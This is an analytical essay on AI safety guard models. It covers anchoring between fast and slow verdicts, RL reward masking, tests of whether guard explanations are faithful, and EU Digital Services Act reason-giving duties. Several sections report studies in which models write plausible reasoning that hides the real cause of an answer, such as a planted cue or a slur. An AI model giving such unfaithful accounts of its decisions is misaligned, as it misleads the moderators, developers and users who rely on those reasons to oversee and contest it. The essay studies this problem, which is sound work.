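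Critiques written by models that already had the label also complicate ThinkGuard's comparison of the two orders. With 15,000 training examples, accuracy was 81.2 per cent with the label first and 78.1 with the explanation first. Wen and colleagues report that label-first was consistently better, though with 9,000 examples its F1 was slightly lower (69.9 against 71.0). The explanation-first guard had the harder task of imitating these critiques without being given the label, so it had to settle on a verdict in its opening words. The result is a fair guide to using critiques of this kind, but it is poor evidence about reasoning that a model writes to find the label.

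### SingGuard's remedy

SingGuard's slow mode puts its opening label, its reasoning and its reviewed answer in three separate fields. The answer field gives the name of the broken rule, or "Safe" if no rule was broken. Supervised training teaches the model this format, and a second training stage is meant to weaken the link between the opening label and the answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The developers use a method called DAPO and choose many inputs where a first impression is unreliable, such as messages that a newly added rule forbids.

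For each input, the model first writes a group of complete outputs, which can differ in their opening labels, reasoning and answers. A program then scores the answer field:

reward = 0.8 × correct polarity + 0.2 × correct category

Each component is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Polarity has the larger weight because a guard that blocks a harmful message under the wrong rule has still blocked it. The program then compares each output with the rest of its group:

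advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In an invented case, a shop has just banned pesticides and a customer asks for weedkiller. The correct answer is the pesticide rule, and the model writes four outputs.

| Opening label | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | pesticides | 1.0 | +0.73 |
| unsafe | pesticides | 1.0 | +0.73 |
| unsafe | dangerous weapons | 0.8 | +0.24 |
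| safe | Safe | 0.0 | −1.70 |

Training makes the tokens of the first three outputs more likely and those of the fourth less likely. The developers mask the opening token, leaving it out of the update.

Without the mask, training would reward the first output's wrong opening label along with the good reasoning that corrected it. Across the group, it would also push the model to open with "unsafe", because the advantages of the two outputs with that label sum to +0.97 and those of the other two sum to −0.97. The model could then get more reward by improving its opening guess and copying it. With the mask, training acts directly only on the reasoning and the answer. The first output, which opens with "safe" and ends with the correct rule, gets as much credit as the second, which was right throughout.

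The mask excludes the opening token from the update, but the model still reads that token while writing the reasoning, and copying it still earns the reward whenever it is correct. If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so a model that always opens with "safe" and always copies it learns nothing from that input. The reward also ignores the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer after a poor argument earns the full reward. The remedy gives the model an incentive to depart from a wrong first label, but doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, or that its stated reasons for doing so are the real ones.

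The published results are consistent with the intended effect but don't isolate it. On tests where the operator changes the rules, accuracy increased from 70.9 per cent after supervised training to 74.2 per cent in slow mode after reinforcement learning. Scores increased by about two points on images and on images combined with text, but barely changed on ordinary text. The ablation, which compares versions of the method with parts removed, doesn't include a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the mask, so the mask's share of the gain is unknown. It also compares only scores and doesn't measure how often the final answer differs from the opening label.

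### Reasoning first, or in a separate call

A reasoning-first guard reverses the order of YuFeng-XGuard's formula. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) writes the probability of a complete output as:

P(rationale | input) × P(verdict | input, rationale)

The detector in that paper judges images that contain text. A program takes the verdict from the last verdict marker in the output, so the model can replace an earlier verdict and does not start with an official label to justify. Before reinforcement learning, however, a warm-up stage trains the same model to give a label in a single token. The model therefore begins reasoning with a well-practised first impression, which may shape the rationale without appearing in it.

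Studies suggest that general reasoning models also tend to keep their first answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. With Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change. When the task was to pick a tool from a fixed list, the answer hardly ever changed. That task is more like moderation than a maths problem is. However, an answer may also stay the same because the question was easy and the first answer was right.

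*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models wrote after their first candidate answer. Most of the later reflections confirmed that answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. Putting the reasoning first may therefore anchor the model to its first few sentences instead of to the label. The model can still change its judgement more than when it gives the verdict first, as happened with the wrongly flagged ToxicChat message, although that change was towards an error.

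An operator can remove anchoring by making a separate call with the policy and the message but not the first verdict. Shared errors remain if the same model answers both calls. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled models 20 times per question on two tests of expert knowledge and looked at the questions where the majority was wrong. Wrong answers fell on the same option more often than an even spread would predict, and for many questions they were all identical. In a second experiment, the models answered directly and then solved the same questions with full reasoning. Between 26 and 62 per cent of the initially wrong answers stayed the same, depending on the test and the model. Some of that persistence only reflects hard questions, which another model might also get wrong, but difficulty alone does not easily explain the clustering.

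Shen and Yao's solution is to send disputed questions to three different models, none of which sees the earlier answers. An alternative that needs only the original model is to show it both of its answers and ask it to choose, but this introduces a different bias, in favour of the later answer. When Qwen3-8B chose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final one, it picked the final one more than 95 per cent of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it never chose that answer on one test and chose it 6.7 per cent of the time on the other. A model can stick with its first answer when it has no other evidence, and still prefer a later answer that has more reasoning behind it.

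### Arguing both sides before deciding

Islam and colleagues' guard, ARBITER, has to make a case for each label before it chooses one. To create the training examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model read each prompt without its label. It separately wrote a safe hypothesis (the strongest harmless reading of the prompt) and an unsafe hypothesis (the strongest harmful reading), each limited to 24 tokens. It then read both in random order and wrote a deliberation of up to 40 tokens on which one the prompt better supported. For a question about picking a lock, the safe hypothesis might describe a tenant without a key, and the unsafe one a burglar.

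Islam and colleagues then added a "winner" token, followed by the final label and the phrases that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. They set the winner token to the reference label whatever the deliberation had concluded, so when the deliberation had favoured the wrong side, the example's verdict contradicted the reasoning before it. SingGuard's consistency checks would remove examples like that. ARBITER's training also includes a small term that pulls the deliberation towards the correct side, so the deliberation and the verdict aren't entirely independent.

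Two people read 200 of the finished guard's outputs. The deliberation matched the final label in about 85 per cent of them and the reference label in about 80 per cent. The winner token and the final label, which come almost next to each other and share a training target, matched in 99.5 per cent. The longer deliberation is less closely tied to either. Some of the mismatches may be deliberations that ran out of tokens before they reached a conclusion. Even so, about one reader in seven would get reasoning that does not support the verdict, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on that reasoning as an explanation.

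The accuracy gain looks modest. ARBITER had a higher F1 than a guard with a single line of reasoning and the same weighted training in seven of nine prompt classification tests, by about one point on average. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.07 for a guard without reasoning. Its two hypotheses are less independent in use than in the training data, because the finished guard writes the safe hypothesis first and can read it while writing the other.

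### What a disagreement rate measures

How much the slow path depends on the fast one can change how often they disagree, even when the inputs and both paths' accuracy stay the same. Suppose the fast path is right 90 per cent of the time. The slow path copies its verdict on some inputs and reaches its own verdict independently on the rest, also with 90 per cent accuracy. Both paths are then right 90 per cent of the time however often the slow one copies, but they disagree less often as copying increases.

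| Inputs on which the slow path copies | Disagreement rate | Chance that an agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 9% | 94.0% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% |

A lower disagreement rate doesn't necessarily mean a more dependable guard. Here, the guard with 3.6 per cent disagreement differs from the one with 18 per cent only in that its slow path copies the first verdict more. The rate also depends on the inputs, since two paths that are both nearly always right will seldom disagree, whatever the design. A single figure such as Na's 5 per cent flip rate doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

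Agreement is weak evidence when the second verdict often copies the first. A matching second verdict raises the chance of being right from 90 per cent to nearly 99 if there is no copying, but only to about 91.5 if there is 80 per cent copying. Shared errors have a similar effect on separate calls to the same model, so few real pairs of paths will do as well as the no-copying case in the top row.

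Developers could measure anchoring by changing the opening label. With SingGuard's slow mode, they could run each input twice, forcing the first label to be "safe" in one run and "unsafe" in the other, and count how often the final answer follows the forced label. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, replacing the model's first answer with a wrong one. If the guard gives the same final answer both times, the opening label did not decide it, but if the answer changes with the label, an explanation that agrees with the first verdict in normal use adds little evidence that the verdict is right.

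## Whether the explanation gives the real grounds of the fast verdict

Because of anchoring, an explanation can agree with a guard's verdict without identifying what led to that verdict. A developer who wants to fix the guard and a user who wants to contest its decision both need to know what the guard actually responded to.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Faithfulness depends on which factors produced the verdict. A factor helped to produce it if the guard would have been less likely to return that verdict without the factor. For an "unsafe" verdict on a message x, the effect of a factor f is:

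effect(f) = p(unsafe | x) − p(unsafe | x with f changed)

A faithful explanation names the factors that had large effects on the verdict and no others. An explanation can be unfaithful because it cites something that made no difference or leaves out something that did. Neither failure is necessarily visible in the text. An explanation can be unfaithful even if a reader finds it convincing (plausibility), it supports the label it accompanies (agreement), and the label is right under the policy (correctness).

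Suppose a woman pastes in a message in which a colleague called her a racial slur, and asks a chatbot how to report him. The guard returns "unsafe", with the explanation that she intends to demean a colleague. A developer then finds that replacing the slur with "idiot" changes the verdict to "safe", while rewriting the request to make its purpose obvious changes nothing. The slur therefore produced the verdict, and the intent cited in the explanation played no part in it.

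| Message | Explanation for "unsafe" | Plausible | Agrees with label | Verdict correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman quotes the slur to report it | User intends to demean a colleague | to a hasty reader | yes | no | no |
| Woman quotes the slur to report it | Message contains a slur | less so, if the policy allows quotation | yes | no | yes |
| Man uses the slur against a colleague | User intends to demean a colleague | yes | yes | yes | no |

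The verdict on the man's message is right, and the explanation supports it and describes the man accurately. But the explanation is unfaithful, because this guard would have flagged the word even in a dictionary entry. A moderator who read the explanation would wrongly conclude that the guard can distinguish abuse from quotation.

The definition is harder to apply when factors overlap. If a message contains two slurs and either is enough for a flag, removing one has no effect, so a tester has to remove both. The definition also concerns only behaviour, so a guard's explanation can be faithful in this sense without describing the guard's internal computation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, treat explanations the same way, as claims that experiments on the input can test.

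### Changing the message

The most direct test is to change what the explanation cites and see whether the verdict changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for general-purpose models. Their program samples 30 answers to a prompt, and an investigating model picks out an odd behaviour and proposes possible causes. It then edits the prompt, samples again and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigating model renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Few readers of the original answer would have guessed that the input names caused the mistake.

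Islam and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test on ARBITER, the guard that generates arguments for both sides before it labels a prompt. After the label, ARBITER lists the exact phrases that made the prompt unsafe. They took prompts that it had correctly flagged, deleted the first phrase on the list, then the first two, then the first three, then all of them, and reran the guard each time. The table gives the average probability of "unsafe" for the three versions of the guard, each tested on data from the same source as its training data.

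| Training and test data | Original | One phrase deleted | Two | Three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Deleting every listed phrase lowered the average probability by 0.44 to 0.81 across all nine pairings of training and test data. This is better evidence than exists for most guards, because it comes from the guard's own behaviour rather than a reader's opinion of the text. Islam and colleagues conclude that the phrases are faithful.

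The results support a weaker claim. The paper reports no control that deleted the same number of other words, so we can't tell how much of the drop any deletion would have caused. Deleting the phrases also tends to make the prompt harmless. "How do I make a bomb at home?" without "make a bomb" is a harmless fragment, and any competent guard would become less confident in its verdict, whatever had first triggered it. On WildGuardMix, the average probability was still 0.56 after the researchers deleted every listed phrase, so for many prompts something outside the list was probably supporting the verdict.

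The test also leaves out false alarms, such as a flag on the woman's report of a slur, which are the cases where a user most needs to know the real trigger. Including them would take little extra work. Replacing phrases instead of deleting them would also help, since replacing a slur with "idiot" changes one thing and keeps the sentence intact.

### Planting a cue

A tester can also add something to the input that should not matter, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote normal-looking arguments for the wrong option,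 almost never mentioning the pattern.

The same year, Lanham and colleagues tested in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* whether a model's final answer changed when they cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. These methods suit a reasoning-first guard. A verdict-first guard writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can only be a report, to be tested for accuracy.

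More recent models do better on planted cues, but unevenly. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added six kinds of hint to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open reasoning models over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models mentioned it in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young gives earlier rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Even the best model left out the deciding factor about one time in ten, although these models wrote their reasoning before answering and could have included the hint as they worked.

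A guard's developer could run the same experiment by adding "a moderator has already approved this message" to a harmful prompt. If the verdict flips to "safe" and the explanation discusses only the harmless wording, the explanation is unfaithful. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a guard that mentions a planted note may still fail to mention a slur or dialect that regularly affects its verdicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that newer models fall for such cues less often, which leaves the test with fewer cases to measure.

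### Predicting the next verdict

Mayne and colleagues start from what a faithful explanation ought to be good for. If it gives a model's real criteria, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer to a second description that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

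gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent. That gain is 10.3 of the 28.8 points needed to reach perfect accuracy, or about 36 per cent. Across the 18 models, the average gain on this measure ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

That is the best recent evidence in favour of self-explanations, but it is less clear how far it applies to moderation. The average gain was 43 per cent on a set of diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Moderation is probably more like the dilemmas, because it also involves conflicting values and borderline cases. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse. In one, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained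 that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it had the car swerve. A moderator who read a principle like that under a guard's verdict would expect the guard to treat both groups alike.

For 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. Explanations can therefore be informative on average and still mislead the reader in a particular case.

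Mayne and colleagues also ran a control that is directly relevant to guards. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first model's internal state, so it could only construct a likely reason for the answer.

| Model explained | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation |
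|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The outsiders achieved between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remainder, which is statistically solid, and attribute it to self-knowledge. The outsiders' share is at least as interesting for anyone who reads a guard's explanations, since it suggests that most of the explanations' predictive value comes from a sensible reading of the case.

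Even the remainder may not reflect self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. Each predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other predicted its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model may describe its own internal states better than another model can simply because it already works in its own internal format, without introspecting. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they leave room for only a small advantage.

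Developers can reward a model during training for reasoning that lets an observer predict its answer to an altered question, as Hase and Potts (2026) did in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 percentage points on planted cues but only 2 on more general questions. If a guard does well on planted cues after such training, its explanations in ordinary use may therefore be little more faithful than before.

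Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat prediction as a measure of usefulness and as only a special case of faithfulness that depends on who is predicting. This caution is fair because an explanation might mention the right factor in words that a reader misunderstands, or help a reader who reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason.

### Looking inside the model

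If a guard's text is unreliable, a tester might instead read or change its internal states. These two methods give very different kinds of evidence. Reading the states, as with Na's probe, shows only that they contain the information.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two tools that turn a model's internal states into sentences. They asked the tools factual questions about what the model was processing, such as the currency of a country named in its input, and put the same questions to a model that saw only the input text. With Llama, the better tool and the text-only model each answered 64 per cent of questions correctly on average. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, by 68 per cent to 61. A high score on these questions was therefore no evidence that a tool had found out anything about the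 model's internal states.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools of this type on a harder task of their own, in which an AI agent read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions named the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. The researchers acknowledge that better tools might help.

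Changing an internal state gives stronger evidence, because it can show that the state affects the verdict. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) did this with LR-GUARD, a faster successor to ARBITER. LR-GUARD uses 32 special tokens for its safe hypothesis, unsafe hypothesis and deliberation, and processes them in one pass with the prompt instead of writing them out. The researchers replaced the internal states at those 32 positions with the states from another prompt of similar length. The guard's confidence in the right answer rose on average when the other prompt had the same correct label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label.

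The silent reasoning therefore influences the verdict, but the experiment does not show whether the sentences LR-GUARD can later produce describe that reasoning accurately. For an explanation to be faithful, the states must be linked to both the verdict and the text.

### RealGuard's explainer

RealGuard also reasons in hidden states. Its separate explainer, which Liu and colleagues built from Llama 3.2 1B, receives three inputs: a marker for which question to answer (whether the request was harmful, whether the assistant refused, or whether the answer was harmful), the text of the conversation, and the guard's hidden states. A small network called a projector translates the states into the explainer's format. The explainer doesn't receive the guard's verdict, so it has to infer the verdict from the hidden states or predict it from the text.

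The explainer was trained on shortened versions of the reasoning GPT-4o had written for GuardReasoner's training data. Qwen3.5-27B picked out the sentences needed to support the reference label, so the explainer learned to reproduce GPT-4o's case for the correct answer. None of the target text came from RealGuard, so information about RealGuard's own grounds for its verdict could enter only through the hidden states.

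Liu and colleagues trained the guard and the explainer side by side but put a block between them. Training normally works backwards from an error, adjusting every component that contributed to it. Here the explainer reads the hidden states, and the adjustment stops before it reaches the guard:

explainer's input = [question marker; conversation text; projector(blocked hidden states)]

The block leaves the values of the states unchanged but sets their gradient, the signal that drives the adjustment, to zero. Errors in the explanations therefore lead to changes in the explainer, the projector and the question markers, but not in the guard. This prevents training for better prose from distorting the verdicts, but it also means that nothing in this training pushes the guard to represent its reasons in a form the explainer can read.

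The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B each explanation with the conversation and had it judge whether the explanation was acceptable, meaning broadly consistent with the conversation and supportive enough for a reviewer to use. In a separate check, they had it predict the label from the explanation, then compared the prediction with the reference label. They repeated both checks with parts of the explainer's input removed.

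| Guard | Explainer's input | Acceptable explanations | Label recovery (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuard-3B | text and hidden states | 86.45% | 83.87 |
| RealGuard-3B | hidden states only | 38.13% | 81.42 |
| RealGuard-8B | text and hidden states | 87.73% | 83.86 |
| RealGuard-8B | hidden states only | 58.95% | 82.07 |
| either | text only | 83.75% | 82.25 |

The text-only explainer received no information from the guard, yet Qwen accepted 83.75 per cent of its explanations. The explainer's input is the same for both guards, so its explanation is too. If the smaller guard flags a message and the larger one passes it, that explanation can support at most one of the two verdicts. It can match a guard's real grounds only by coincidence. A guard's developers could therefore get a similar acceptability score with an explainer that has no connection to the guard.

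Neither score depends on the guard's verdict. Acceptability compares the explanation with the conversation, and label recovery compares it with the reference label. If the guard wrongly passed a message and the explainer explained well why it was harmful, both scores would go up. People who judged 386 of the explanations by the same criteria agreed with Qwen about 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Qwen applied the criteria sensibly, but the criteria don't include faithfulness.

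The hidden states raised acceptability by 2.7 points for the smaller guard and 4.0 for the larger. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the states carry information specific to the decision, and they may be right. But the states may simply contain a better interpretation of the conversation than a one-billion-parameter explainer can produce by itself. Li and colleagues found support for this kind of doubt when they reconstructed the input text from a model's internal states and could answer many of their test questions from the reconstruction alone. The gains also come from representative runs rather than averages over several runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

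None of this proves that RealGuard's explanations are unfaithful. A fair test would keep the conversation fixed, swap in hidden states from another message, and see whether the verdict and the explanation changed together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness for review "does not establish causal faithfulness" and that fluent explanations can support incorrect decisions. In their example, a user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and the assistant answers that it is not, though digoxin is a heart drug that can kill in overdose. RealGuard labelled the answer unharmful, and the explainer described it as factual information without negative implications.

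### Reconstructed reasoning and the teacher's text

LR-GUARD also produces an explanation on request, and its training works the opposite way. Errors in the explanations adjust both the guard and the component that writes the explanations. This pushes the guard to keep its internal states readable, but making them readable could also change the verdicts.

LR-GUARD learned to reproduce target text from its teacher, ARBITER: a safe hypothesis, an unsafe hypothesis and a deliberation for each prompt. Islam and colleagues scored how closely the reproductions matched ARBITER's originals, and the averages were between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning. A human annotator compared 100 examples and found that 72 preserved the sense of all three parts. In 85 of the 100, the conclusion of the reproduced deliberation matched LR-GUARD's own label.

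An explanation can resemble the teacher's without being faithful. ARBITER, the teacher, is a separate model, and its text describes its own decision, if it describes any. LR-GUARD could reproduce that text word for word and still have flagged the prompt because of a single noun. Some resemblance would also be likely even if the silent reasoning contributed nothing, because both models start from the same prompt and the component that rebuilds the reasoning can read it. The RealGuard experiment shows how large such an effect can be. Islam and colleagues report no version that works from the prompt alone.

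Part of the training may even cause the explanation to diverge from the verdict. When ARBITER had the wrong label for a prompt, the researchers trained LR-GUARD on the correct label instead of ARBITER's decision. They describe no such exception for the reconstructed text. On those prompts, LR-GUARD apparently learned to give the correct label while reproducing a deliberation that may have supported the wrong one. This could explain some of the 15 cases in which the deliberation and the label disagreed.

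### Does an unfaithful explanation still help a reviewer?

People also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In similar experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. These outsiders did what RealGuard's text-only explainer does, and their success suggests that the participants were also working out a likely reason instead of remembering the real one. In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the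 more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for reasons. Participants missed about three-quarters of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

Courts and workplaces manage with such reasons, and a defender of guard explanations could say that moderators can too. A moderator has to decide whether a message breaks the policy. If the explanation points to a threat in the ninth paragraph of a long conversation, the moderator can read that paragraph. It doesn't matter whether the threat or something else caused the guard's verdict, because the moderator is judging the message, not the guard.

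This is a good argument, and RealGuard's figures support it. Most of its explanations were good enough for a reviewer to use, with or without access to the guard. But the argument assumes that the moderator judges afresh. An explanation that nearly always supports the guard's verdict may persuade more than it informs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of 100 flagged messages are violations and 20 are false alarms.

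| | Without an explanation | With an explanation for the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that the moderator upholds, of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| False alarms that the moderator clears, of 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 87 | 87 |

The moderator makes the same number of correct decisions with or without the explanation, so it would look harmless in a study that measured only accuracy. But with the explanation, the number of innocent users whose messages stay blocked rises from 5 to 11. Whether real moderators behave like this would have to be tested. Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar with AI readers. When they trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Expert moderators might likewise do better without the explanation.

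If the benefit comes from a second reading of the message, the guard's own explanation is also a poor way to get it. A separate model that has not seen the verdict could point out the evidence on both sides, and the moderator would know it was a second opinion. Other jobs require the real grounds for the verdict. A developer who believes the guard flagged the woman's message because of her supposed intent will collect training examples about intent, and the guard will keep flagging quoted slurs. Anyone who wants to know whether a guard treats one dialect or religion more harshly than another also needs the real grounds.

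### When a platform owes its users reasons

In the European Union, giving reasons is often a legal duty. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a hosting service must send a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it imposes a restriction, such as removing a post, making it less visible or suspending an account, because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty does not apply if the service has no contact details for the user or the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. It would cover a guard that takes down posts on a social network. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that declines a private request, because the chatbot may not count as a hosting service.

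Article 17 requires the statement to include two different kinds of explanation. If the service relies on its terms, it must name the rule and explain why the content is incompatible with it. This is a justification, and a careful outsider can write one from the post and the rule. The service must also give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision". This is much closer to faithfulness, because it concerns what happened when the service decided. The service must also tell the user about any use of automated means in the decision.

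A service might argue that the decision is legally its own and not the guard's. This holds if an employee reads the post, considers the guard's explanation and adopts it, because the service has then relied on the reasons in its statement. But when a guard removes a post by itself and another component writes the reasons afterwards, nobody has relied on those reasons, and the service is sending the user an account of a decision that may not have been made that way. The Act does not define what it means for a neural network to rely on a fact, so it is uncertain how strictly regulators and courts will read the phrase.

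Article 17 also requires the information to be precise enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively, including an internal complaint and an appeal to an outside body. Suppose the woman had posted the abusive message publicly to expose her colleague, and the platform told her that it had removed the post because she intended to demean him. She would gather evidence of her good intentions. She might win, since Article 20 does not allow a platform to decide complaints by automated means alone, and a person would probably see that she was quoting. But the platform would not learn about the fault in its guard from her complaint, and the guard would remove the next post that quoted the same word.

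A platform can do better with existing methods. Before it sends the statement, it can replace the phrases the explanation cites, run the guard again and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the platform can tell the user that an automated system flagged the post, that the flag depended on a particular word, and which rule the platform believes the post breaks. With a fast guard, the check takes a few extra passes of some tens of milliseconds each, and only restricted posts need it.

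## Which path is more often right

A guard's reasoning may lead to better verdicts even if it does not explain the fast verdict. This is difficult to test because guards that reason usually also differ from other guards in size, training data and base model. The most informative experiments change only whether the model reasons. In most of these, the difference on standard tests is about a point or less.

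### The case that reasoning adds little

The LeanGuard experiments are the most direct evidence for this. Besides the small Llama model described earlier, Na trained T5 with and without reasoning, and ModernBERT on labels alone, training each version three times. The scores are F1 averaged over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, spotting harmful answers, and recognising refusals.

| Model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1, labels only |
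|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

T5 lost seven points when it had to reason. Na thinks this reflects a weakness in how such models continue from their own text, and bases the argument on the nearly equal Llama scores instead. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and scores each label. It can't write reasoning, but it beat the released GuardReasoner models with one billion and three billion parameters, which scored 82.05 and 82.50.

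ModernBERT's score is good evidence that a small classifier can be enough for these tests. It is weaker evidence about reasoning because, as Na acknowledges, ModernBERT also has a different design and newer pretraining. Ordinary training choices matter about as much as reasoning here. Training the encoder longer raised its score to 83.37, a larger change than removing the reasoning made to Llama's score.

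Na also argues that reasoning guards are not more robust to mistakes in their training labels. The encoder still scored 80.56 after Na corrupted 30 per cent of its training labels. But Na did not run the same test on a reasoning guard, so we don't know which is more robust.

### Information and computation

There is also a theoretical argument that reasoning cannot help. Let X be the input, R the guard's reasoning and Y the correct label. Then:

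I(Y; R | X) = 0

The left side is the mutual information between the label Y and the reasoning R given the input X, which is how much R reduces the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It is zero because the guard produces R from X and random choices unrelated to Y. For example, if a user asks for the lethal dose of a heart drug, the guard can't find out whether the user is a nurse by writing several paragraphs about it.

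The same argument applies to long multiplication. The numbers 47 and 86 already determine their product, so writing 3,760 and 282 on the way to 4,042 adds no information, but most people still need those steps. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens before choosing a label gives it more computation. Na accepts this reply, calls the information argument "real but weak", and relies on measurements instead.

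One of these measurements is the low flip rate described earlier. Another is the AUC of 0.926 for a single linear score taken from the encoder's internal representation, which means that a randomly chosen harmful input has a 92.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Na infers that the task has no step-by-step structure for reasoning to use.

That inference is doubtful. The encoder's output layer is linear, so training pushes its representation to separate the two classes linearly. The AUC mostly confirms that the encoder is accurate, which we already knew. The 7 per cent of pairs that the encoder misorders could also be the ones that need more steps.

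RealGuard provides a more direct test of whether extra computation helps. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of each GuardReasoner model without any further written reasoning. One version gave its labels immediately, and the other first took silent steps in its hidden states. The silent steps raised the mean F1 from 81.50 to 82.18 for the one-billion-parameter model, from 82.98 to 84.03 for the three-billion, and from 82.95 to 83.97 for the eight-billion. These are single runs, so chance may account for part of the gain. But the gain appears at all three sizes, which suggests that extra computation can help a little even when the guard writes out no reasoning.

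### Answers, prompts and images

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) extended the comparison to guards that also read images. ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter guard, gives a verdict in one pass. Na trained it on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL, a three-billion-parameter reasoning guard, but left the reasoning out of the examples.

| Test | ResponseGuard, F1 | GuardReasoner-VL, F1 |
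|---|---|---|
| Answers, text only | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Answers, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| Prompts, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Prompts, harmful images (HarmImg) | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Prompts, with images (SPA-VL) | 82.41 | 86.47 |

The fast guard was slightly better than the reasoning guard on answers, slightly worse on text prompts, and four to five points worse on the two sets of prompts with images. It took about 0.07 seconds per verdict, while the reasoning guard took ten seconds.

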